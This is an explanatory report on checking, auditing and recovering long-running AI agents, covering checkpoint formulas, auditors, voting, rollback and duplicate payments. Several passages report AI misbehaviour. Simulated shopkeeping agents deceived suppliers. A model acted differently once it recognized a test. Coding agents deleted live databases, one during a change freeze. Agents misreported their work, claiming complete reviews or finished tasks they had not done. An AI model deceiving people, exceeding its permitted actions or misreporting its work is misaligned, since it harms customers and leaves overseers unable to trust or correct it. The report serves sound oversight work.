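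Current models do far better in the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for one simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances from September of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, at $11,182.

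The balance is easy to check, but it doesn't show how the agent earned the money. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real owner who checked only the year-end balance would see a healthy profit and might not learn about the deception until it led to a legal dispute.

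The simulation may also misrepresent how a model would behave in a real business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from a paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It then placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, and finished 12th. Some of its suspicions were reasonable, since suppliers in the simulation do cheat and go bankrupt. But when a model has recognized the test, a low score is weak evidence of its skill as a shopkeeper.

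### Office and research work

For much office work, the only available check is a person who knows what good work looks like. Epoch AI tested models on its own regular tasks, using its staff's standards. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use the same sort of tools as an employee.

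In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. An article that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be useless until someone finds and fixes its faults. In November, Hong reported on six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for an employee. Progress has still been quick. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

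METR, the organization that measures time horizons, found a similar gap in research on AI itself. The November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

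The zero is striking but hard to interpret without a human comparison, because researchers also discard many of their own ideas. The second task includes such a comparison. Its result also matters for using one model to review another's work, since grading arguments is a large part of that job.

A model can be strong on one kind of task and weak on another. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later evaluated Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and on a test of conceptual argument.

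METR (2026) concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can verify, but probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

Choosing the wrong measure of success is especially harmful in an unsupervised run. An agent that does this at the start can do every later step correctly and still produce something nobody wants, and its tests won't reveal the mistake because the agent chose them itself.

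### Better checks or better training

There are two main explanations for why agents do better on checkable work. One is that the checker catches their mistakes during the run. The other is that AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt, and a program can score mathematics and code far more easily than a research plan. On this view, models are more skilled at checkable work even when no checker is present.

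If agents succeed at a kind of work because a checker is available, an organization can make a new kind of work suitable by building a checker for it. If they succeed because of their training, the new checker will mostly show how often the agent fails, and the organization may have to wait for a better model.

The records of the first Fermat run support the first explanation. Agents misremembered results, approved false lemmas and cancelled terms on the wrong side of an equation, even though models have had a lot of training in this field. The final proof was correct because Lean and the other agents caught the mistakes that mattered. SlopCodeBench also supports the first explanation, since agents that could not see the tests rarely passed all of them, even though they were writing code. But its problems are demanding, and nobody has published the same experiment with the tests visible.

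The best evidence for the second explanation comes from DELEGATE-52. In the main experiment, no model had a checker for any kind of document, yet Python files survived almost intact while most other documents did not. Checks during the run can't explain that difference, so the models must have already been better at handling Python. Laban and colleagues connect this advantage to training on tasks with verifiable rewards. It could also come from the large amount of Python in the text that models learn from, or from Python's structure, since the models also did better on other repetitive, highly structured documents, such as records of chess games.

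Judgment tasks are hard to check during a run and hard to score in training, so the poor results on them fit both explanations and don't help us choose between the two.

Both are probably true, and the earlier formula for the chance of a lasting error at each step, e(1 − c), shows how they combine. Training mainly lowers the step error rate, e, and a checker mainly raises the share of errors repaired, c. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps in familiar work and 5% in unfamiliar work. If a checker gets 90% of errors repaired, the familiar work has a lasting error on one step in 1,000. The checker would have to get 98% repaired to match that rate in the unfamiliar work.

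An agent that lacks a skill often can't repair an error even after a checker has found it. The run then fails visibly, which is better than an undetected error. This makes some unfamiliar work worth trying when little is lost if the attempt fails.

Neither explanation accounts for the early Fermat attempts, which failed even though the agents were writing in a language with an excellent checker and in a field that suits their training. The agents lacked a reliable record of what remained to be done. A job that a program can check piece by piece may therefore be a poor choice for a long run if nobody has worked out how the pieces fit together.

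Many jobs contain both kinds of work, and people can often separate them. In a software project, an engineer can choose the overall design and then give an agent a component with a clear specification and thorough tests. In a research project, a person can decide what to measure and leave the agent to run the measurements. Editing a long contract is harder to divide, because the agent could have changed almost any sentence without flagging it.

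## Deciding how often to check

Suppose an agent edits a long contract overnight, and a lawyer who never misses an error reads the result in the morning. If the agent misread a key definition in the first hour, the lawyer will notice, but the agent will have to redo every later edit that relied on it. An earlier check would have saved most of that work. Checks also take time, so there is a best interval between them, at least for mistakes the agent can fix by redoing work. Wrong payments, messages and deletions need a different rule.

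### What waiting costs

Assume that lasting errors, meaning those the agent doesn't repair itself, arrive at random at a constant rate of r per hour, and that all later work rests on the first one. By hour x of a run, the chance that an error has already occurred is 1 − e^(−rx). This is also the chance that the work done at that moment is wasted. Adding it up over a run of T hours gives the average waste:

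wasted hours = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

At a rate of one error per 20 hours (r = 0.05), a 16-hour run reviewed only at the end wastes an average of about 5 hours of work. 45% of runs have no error and waste nothing, while the other 55% waste about 9 hours each. Checking every 2 hours instead reduces the average waste to a little under 0.1 hours per stretch, or about 0.8 hours across all eight.

These figures hold only if the reviewer can tell when the first error happened and the harness can restore the state just before it. A reviewer who knows only that the result is wrong has to send the agent back to the last state known to be correct. If the only review comes at the end, the agent has to start over, and the second attempt can fail too.

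### The best interval

Engineers of large computers have studied this problem for decades. A machine with 100,000 processors, each of which fails once a century, fails about every nine hours. Long jobs therefore save their state at regular intervals so they can resume from a recent *checkpoint*. In *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024), Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues derive the best interval for two kinds of failure.

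The simpler kind is a crash, which the system notices at once. Let C be the cost of a checkpoint, μ the mean time between failures and W the working time between checkpoints. Saving adds C/W to each hour of work. A crash comes halfway through a stretch on average and destroys W/2, so crashes add W/(2μ). The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula, named after two researchers who worked on it:

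W = √(2Cμ)

A silent error comes to light only when a check at the end of the stretch finds it, and the job then has to redo the whole stretch. Errors therefore add W/μ per hour, twice as much as crashes, and the best interval is shorter:

W = √(Cμ)

Here C includes both the check and the save, but saving an agent's files usually takes seconds, so nearly all of C is the check. If a check takes 10 minutes and the agent makes one lasting error per 20 hours (1,200 minutes), the best interval is √(10 × 1,200), or about 110 minutes. The crash formula gives 155 minutes.

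The table applies this to a 16-hour job. The last column assumes that the agent redoes every stretch that fails its check until it passes. A stretch of W hours needs e^(rW) attempts on average, and each attempt takes W + C hours.

| Time between checks | Work wasted after the first error, first attempt only | Total time, with checks and redone stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5.0 hours | 36.0 hours |
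| 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 24.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 20.4 hours |
| 2 hours | 0.8 hours | 19.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.4 hours | 19.6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 hours | 21.9 hours |

The total overhead of checks and redone work barely changes for intervals between one and four hours, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. By the simple formula, an interval twice or half the best one raises that overhead by only 25%, and someone would have to misjudge the error rate by a factor of four to be that far off. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a real case involving crashes during the training of a language model on 504 graphics processors. In the early phases, the team saved about a third as often as the formula recommends. It later shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, and the total overhead of saves and lost work came to 1.82%, close to the theoretical minimum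 of 1.72%.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the silent-error rule on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations, each starting from the previous answer, and got 4.9% of the steps wrong. A program checked the result every few steps and, when it found an error, returned the model to the last verified answer. The researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they tried, those that used the fewest calls in total were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. The square-root formula gives 4.5, 9 and 18. When a check counted as one call, checking every four steps used the equivalent of 24 calls per chain. Checking every step would have used about 34, and checking only at the end about 35.

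A harness can also save the agent's state more often than anyone checks it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses this arrangement. When a check fails, the reviewer tests earlier saves to find the last sound one. Testing the middle of the remaining saves halves the search each time, so three tests are enough for seven saves. The agent then loses little more than the work done after the error, and the best interval moves towards the 155 minutes given by the crash formula.

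This works only if a sound checkpoint still exists. In one of their examples, a supercomputer kept its three latest checkpoints during a ten-day job. When each checkpoint took 10 minutes to save, the best interval between checkpoints was about 100 minutes, and the risk of ending up with no sound checkpoint was 1 in 2,617. Cutting the save time to one minute shortened the best interval to less than 35 minutes, but the three checkpoints then covered less than two hours, and the risk rose to about 1 in 2.

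### Choosing the numbers

The formula works only if the check and the agent's work are measured in the same unit, and an hour of a reviewer's time usually costs more than an hour of an agent's. If it costs ten times as much, a 10-minute check costs as much as 100 minutes of agent time, and the best interval grows to nearly six hours.

The calculation of the best interval should include only the fixed part of a check, such as opening the log and recalling the task, which takes about as long for a short stretch as for a long one. The total reading time is similar however the reviewer divides the log. If only 4 of the 10 minutes are fixed, the best interval falls from 110 minutes to 69. Zhao, Guo and colleagues point out that if the effort of a check is strictly proportional to the number of steps, the best policy is to check every step.

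The error rate has to be estimated from a trial on similar work, and even a trial without any lasting errors is weak evidence that the rate is low. If an agent works for 60 hours without a lasting error, we can be 95% confident only that such errors are at least 20 hours apart on average.

### Where the formula breaks down

Assuming a constant error rate is convenient but unrealistic. Even in the chains of calculations, where every step was of the same kind, the chance of a wrong answer varied sharply from one point to another. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues explain that the intervals should get longer if the rate falls during a job. METR's data do not show whether agents' error rates fall within a task, but the errors that ruin a run tend to occur early, which is a reason to make the first check early.

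*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) supports this. In the study, 48 participants oversaw simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers used a model to schedule checks, taking into account the time needed to confirm a result, find an error and redo the work. Compared with a single check at the end, this cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because participants only had to review the latest steps. The researchers had planted an error in almost every trial, so the average saving would be smaller with an agent that rarely fails.

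The best interval also depends on how the run is going. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 inspect the work of a coding agent based on the weaker GPT-5-mini and give it advice. They separated 300 bug-fixing tasks into those the agent had solved alone and those it had failed. On the 155 failed tasks, the agent succeeded 24% of the time with an inspection every 3 steps, compared with 14% with one every 15 steps. On the others, success stayed at 88% or higher at every interval, so the extra inspections mostly used up tokens.

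Nobody knows in advance which group a new task belongs to, so the researchers built a monitor that lengthens the interval between checks while the run seems to be going well. If the run is going badly, the monitor discards the agent's next action and returns to the shortest interval. With the monitor, the agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it had without supervision. Some of that gain must come from the advice rather than its timing.

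The formula also assumes that an error spoils the entire stretch. If an agent misreads one of 200 unrelated invoices, the reviewer can correct that invoice alone. If the agent has to redo only a quarter of the stretch after a typical error, the best interval between checks doubles. But items that seem independent can still share an error. For example, an agent that misunderstands a tax rule may get every invoice wrong.

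Real checks miss some errors, which is a reason to check more often. If each check has an even chance of finding an error, finding it takes two checks on average, and the error spoils two stretches of work instead of one. The best interval in the example then falls from 110 minutes to 77. This estimate is optimistic, because a reviewer who misunderstands the task may miss the same error every time. A different reviewer might catch that error, but more frequent checks by the same one would not help.

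Reviewer time is often the scarcest resource. An agent that works for 110 minutes and then waits for a 10-minute check needs a twelfth of one person's time, so twelve such agents would occupy a reviewer completely. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Beyond some point, adding checks may therefore reduce the number of errors reviewers find, an effect that none of these formulas includes.

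### Actions that cannot be undone

All of these calculations measure an error by the time it takes to redo the work. That measure doesn't work for a payment to the wrong account, because returning the agent to a saved state doesn't bring the money back.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and deleted both the database and its backups in nine seconds.

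According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realized the token allowed this. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation, which The Verge advises readers to treat with caution.

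Checking every two hours, or even every minute, would not have prevented this. Only a review before the command ran could have stopped it, and the reviewer would have needed to know what the command would delete. The problem had started in staging, a copy of the system for testing, so a request to delete a volume identified only by a code might have looked routine, and a busy engineer might have approved it. The same engineer would have been very unlikely to approve a request that named the live database and all its backups.

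An agent's judgment of what it can undo is not a safe guide. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that it could not reverse the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The opposite error, in which an agent wrongly concludes that it can restore something, is more dangerous.

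Whether to review an action in advance depends on the possible loss, not on the time since the last check. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one costs $50,000, and a reviewer would catch 90% of the wrong ones. Each review saves $45 on average, far more than a two-minute look costs. At the same rates, reviewing an internal message that would cost $20 to correct saves about two cents. A team can therefore require approval for a short list of actions and let the agent do the rest, which also keeps the number of requests low. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could make checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

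Undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that proposes changes to its own rules, tested with simulated money. For two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each change, and vetoed two of six proposals, though both had passed the automatic checks. When the agent could change its rules without approval, it added 19, and the operator later removed 11. These numbers are too small to compare the two policies. But deleting a bad rule does not reverse the trades the agent made under it, and with real money, any losses from those trades would have remained.

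### When conditions change during the wait

An agent can often prepare irreversible actions without carrying them out. It can draft 30 emails or queue a set of payments, and a person can release them all at the next regular check. Until then, the agent can correct any of them. The disadvantage is that the facts behind a decision may change while it waits for approval.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a factory supplied with parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. Meanwhile, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer. Someone else at the factory could order the same parts, making the approved order a duplicate. A reviewer who reads the log afterwards may find no faulty step, because each decision was right when the agent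 or the manager made it.

If the price changes once every ten days on average, it has an 18% chance of changing during a two-day wait. If it changes once a day on average, the chance is 86%, so asking the manager to approve an exact figure is of little use. The manager can approve a range instead, such as any price up to $5,000 until Friday, provided that the stock is still low.

The agent then has to read the price and stock level again immediately before ordering, and ask for a new approval if either is outside the agreed terms. While it waits for the manager's answer, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on it. If the manager refuses, any work that assumed approval is lost. An approved deletion needs the same check, since a volume that was empty when the engineer approved the request may contain customer data two days later.

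## Building checks and recovery into the run

Checking every two hours limits how much work an error can spoil, but only if the check finds the error and the agent can return to a sound state. Wang and colleagues, who described the renamed account, estimated which measures would have addressed the errors in their 95 failed runs. They counted a measure if it would have exposed the error and could have acted on the part of the system that had gone wrong. They could count several measures for the same run.

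| Measure | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A written contract for the task, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the real environment | 43% |
| A rule that stops a stalled run | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

These are Claude's judgments about finished logs, not results from trials. Claude knew each run had failed, which probably makes a judge look more useful than it would be halfway through a run. Tests may rank low because most of the runs were on research questions, which rarely come with tests.

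### Tests, proof checkers and the real environment

A verifier is a check outside the agent that decides whether a piece of work is correct. The strictest kind is a proof checker, such as Lean in the Fermat project, but few jobs can use one. Tests are more widely available. They take few resources to run once someone has written them, but they miss anything their author didn't think of. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit them.

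In office work, the most useful check is often to compare what the agent believes with the real state of the environment. A harness can query the database, list the sent messages or reopen the saved file. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much such checks help when a request gets no reply. The agents worked with six simulated services, such as billing and email, and were told to perform every action exactly once. Sometimes a service carried out a request but its confirmation was lost. The six strongest models almost always looked at the service's records before trying again, and repeated the action in 0.5% of these runs. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

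Checking the records before retrying is less reliable when the records are out of date. Agents that checked still repeated 13.4% of actions when the records lagged behind, compared with 0.8% when they were up to date.

A verifier's overall accuracy can hide the share of real errors it accepts, so a buyer should ask for that share. If 10% of an agent's results are wrong, a verifier that accepts all the good results and 30% of the bad ones is right 97% of the time. A verifier that accepts everything is still right 90% of the time.

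### Why rereading is a weak check

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own answer. Jie Huang and colleagues argued against relying on this check in their 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the finding, self-correction without outside feedback can fail to improve reasoning or even make it worse.

A model that rereads its own work gets no new information. If it misread a delivery date, the wrong date is still in its context, and an answer based on that date will look consistent. Reviewing can also introduce errors. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then on review corrects 20% of its wrong answers but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gains four percentage points and loses four, so accuracy stays at 80%.

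Revision works better when the model gets new information, such as a test result or search results. It can also help to have the model answer separate questions about its draft without looking at the draft.

Later models have improved mainly at gathering outside evidence, as the strongest models did in Li's experiment, but they are still unreliable judges of their own work. Wang and colleagues cite Rahman and colleagues' 2026 study of 2,518 agent runs, in which agents rarely caught their own errors. In another study, by Smyth and colleagues, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In Li's experiment, agents that had repeated an action reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

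A second model adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the first. Luca Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) tested AI monitors that approve payments. Only a shared source of evidence reliably fooled them. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. At the same level of safety, the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

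### Written criteria and a separate auditor

An agent that decides when its own job is complete can lower its standard when the work gets difficult. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the specification before the run in a task contract, which also records what lies outside the task and what evidence the agent must provide. The agent can then revise its plan without changing the standard. For the agent that renamed an account, one line forbidding changes to the user directory would have given any checker a reason to object. Writing a contract takes time, and checks that rely on the contract will not catch a mistake in it.

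Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles.

1. A manager keeps a record of the task's requirements, the files produced and the facts established, and marks each item as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It picks one unfinished requirement and writes a subtask with its own acceptance criteria. It has no access to the computer, so it can't do the work itself.
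2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, with a limit of 30 minutes.
3. An auditor has five minutes to inspect the result with read-only tools. It can use the executor's report to find the relevant files, but has to confirm the result from the files themselves.

The manager marks a requirement complete only if the audit supports it. The harness then discards the executor's history and starts another round, up to 25 in total. If the auditor changes a file that matters to the task, its report no longer counts as evidence of completion.

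The original task is the fixed standard in this design, but the manager writes the detailed criteria during the run. If the manager misunderstands the task, it can write the wrong criteria. An organization can reduce this risk by having a person write the main criteria at the start.

In one test, the agent had to apply heading styles to a document through the menus of LibreOffice, an office program. Working alone, the agent edited the underlying file instead. The headings looked right, but the run scored zero because the agent had ignored the required method. The three-role version scored 0.89 out of 1. In that run, the executor used the menus, and the auditor checked the file to confirm the style of all 15 headings.

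The design raised the share of tasks completed by Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with a command line. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the share rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop workflows, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 of 34 tasks with the design, up from 7 without it. This comparison is less direct because the new harness could also use the command line, while the baseline took single actions on the screen. All these comparisons introduce the record, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so they don't isolate the auditor's contribution.

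The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. Total token use rose to 2.3 times the baseline on WeaveBench but fell by 24% on Terminal-Bench. On 17 game-related tasks, Qwen's average use tripled while Opus's fell by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repeat rounds. Results on some short analytical tasks got worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that the design helps less when the obstacle is one difficult step rather than the length of the run.

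Their auditor does not see the executor's trajectory, which keeps the executor's reasoning from influencing it. But the auditor may miss a web page that the executor read and ignored, or a harmful action that left no trace in the files. A judge that reads the trajectory could find both.

Reading trajectories is difficult. Wang and colleagues report that the best model scored only 11% at diagnosing errors on TRAIL, a 2025 test with 148 annotated agent runs. Newer models may do better. For important work, one auditor can first inspect the result without the trajectory, and another can then search the trajectory for forbidden actions and ignored evidence.

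### Voting on small steps

A harness can also run each step several times and take the most common answer. If each try is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. This raises the chance of completing a 500-step job from 0.7% to about 86%, at three times the cost in model calls. With five tries per step, the chance is 99.5%.

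Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and their system, MAKER, made every one correctly.

Each move went to fresh calls of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

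pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. At one error in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs need few extra votes per step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. But the model repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced this problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

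Shared errors can cancel much of the benefit of majority voting. Suppose that on one step in 1,000, the model is wrong 90% of the time. A majority of three would be wrong on that step 97% of the time. If the error rate on all other steps is still 1%, the chance of completing a 500-step job falls from 86% to 53%. Adding more votes would make the wrong answer on that step even more likely.

Voting also needs a task that divides into small pieces. Complete attempts at a 500-step job almost never agree on the correct sequence, because nearly every one contains an error. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

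Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide into small steps. A few numbers describe the position, each move has one right answer under the given strategy, and a program can tell whether two answers match. Choosing the structure of a report has none of these features. Voting is still useful for small parts of office work, such as reading an amount from an invoice. If the step is an action, the agents should vote on which action to take, and the harness should then carry it out once.

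### Returning to an earlier state

After a check finds an error, the files may still be damaged and the agent's context may still be full of failed attempts, so a checkpoint has to cover both. If the harness restores only the files, the context will describe changes that no longer exist, and restoring only the context will leave changes in the files that the context doesn't include.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files at every decision. An agent that concludes it is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note, so the agent can try something else.

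The researchers tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 hidden criteria. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program describes the first criterion the work does not meet. The run ends if this is the same criterion for five submissions in a row. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
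| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but leaving the damaged files in place was worse than having no rewind at all.

In one task, an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library, then ran a catalogue tool with the wrong setting. The tool overwrote six deliberately broken test files. An agent that continued from there made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent started over after each failure, which restored the original files but lost the repairs. It failed 26 times. An agent using AgentRewind made the same mistake, but it returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept the repairs and finished the job.

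MettleBench suits AgentRewind because many of the benchmark's tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind needs outside feedback to show that a run is stuck, so a silent error may never trigger a rewind. Many errors are also in the plan itself, which is why Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

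Rolling back can also damage good work done after the error. *DART* (2026) describes a system that refuses to roll back a step if later, completed work has used its output, or if the rollback would go back past an action that can't be undone. Such protection is uncommon, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

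If an agent paid someone after the checkpoint, the restored context contains no memory of the payment, and the agent may pay again.

Banks and other services have a standard protection against repeated requests, in which the sender attaches a unique label called an idempotency key or *request key*. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result and does nothing more. This works well for ordinary programs, which resend exactly the same request.

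After a restore, a language model writes the request again, often with a new key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes while confirming the receipt. The harness restores it to a point before the transfer, so the agent makes the transfer again under a new reference, and Bob gets $1,000. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten restored runs paid twice, while none of ten runs without a restore did. The researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions and having a model compare each new request with it, but had not built this system.

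Idempotency keys prevent repeated actions only if the service accepts them and the sender reuses the same key when it retries. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks in which a confirmation got lost. Adding keys reduced the share of runs with a repeated action only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the services supported them. The models repeated no actions on those three services when they used keys.

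Li found a larger benefit when every service accepted keys. Agents attached them in 98% of runs without being told to, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Keys were especially useful when the original request was slow to arrive. Without them, an agent would check the records, find nothing and send a second request, and both would go through. This happened in 56% of such runs with the strongest models. With keys, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate, but both retries that used a new key did. The harness, not the model, should therefore create the key, for example from the invoice number.

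Waiting before the retry can replace keys only if the request's delay has a known limit. When requests always arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs and added about 47 minutes to the average run. Using keys succeeded in 92% of runs with no added delay.

*Durable execution* protects against crashes more generally. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains that the software records the result of each step that affects the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts but skips the steps with a recorded result. An agent that has already paid Bob therefore gets the old confirmation back and doesn't have to decide again whether to pay him.

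Durable execution leaves a gap if the crash comes after the bank makes the payment but before the software records it. The software then has to send the request again, so it still needs a key. It should save the whole request, including the key, before sending it the first time. Durable execution also doesn't protect an agent that deliberately returns to an earlier point and discards the later records. And it preserves the record of a payment whether or not the payment was correct.

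### When to stop and when to ask

A harness can stop an agent that is making no progress with a stopping rule that counts repeated failures, rounds or money spent, which requires no understanding of the task. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, an agent without such a rule spent more than 400 steps on an unresponsive dialog box. A stopping rule can't detect an agent making steady progress in the wrong direction.

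The five-failure rule can also stop a run that would have succeeded. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that the rule had ended and asked the agent to try a different approach. Four succeeded without rewinding to an earlier state, and 15 succeeded with a rewind. Stopping is therefore most useful when something new follows, such as a rewind, a fresh agent or a question to a person.

Asking a person can work better than an unreliable check. Some services in Li's experiment gave agents no way to see whether a request had gone through. The strongest models asked a simulated operator in 87% of these cases and repeated the action in only 13%. When they could look at up-to-date records, they usually relied on those and repeated the action in 28% of cases, mostly because the original request had not yet arrived. The operator took 15 simulated minutes to answer and could see what had actually happened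 to the request, which a real colleague may not be able to do.

As with approvals, whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely a wrong decision is and how much harm it would do. Agents are poor at estimating how likely they are to be wrong, so it is safer to define in advance when they should ask. For example, an agent can ask when two sources disagree, when an action is outside its written authority, or when it cannot confirm a result.

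A run becomes impractical if too many conditions trigger a question to a person. An agent that consults someone on 10% of the steps in a 500-step job interrupts them 50 times, which takes more than four hours at five minutes per interruption.

Good triggers for human review can reduce the number of reviews needed without a better model. *READY or Not* (Chatrath and colleagues, 2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%, probably because the second system was better at picking out the cases that needed help.

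### A plan for paying invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to process 200 supplier invoices overnight by matching each one to a purchase order and a delivery record, then preparing the payment. The numbers in this plan are only a starting point, and the company should adjust them after a trial.

| Place in the run | Check | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | An accountant writes the criteria: every invoice ends as ready, held or rejected, with a reason, and the agent may not edit supplier records | Unfinished work, actions outside the task |
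| Reading an invoice | Three fresh model calls read the amount and account number, and any disagreement puts the invoice on hold | Random misreadings |
| Matching | A program compares the invoice with the order, the delivery record and the account number on file | Wrong amounts, changed account numbers |
| After 10 invoices, then every 50 | A read-only auditor compares the accounting records with the criteria, and the harness saves the files and context if they agree | Misunderstood rules, false reports of completion |
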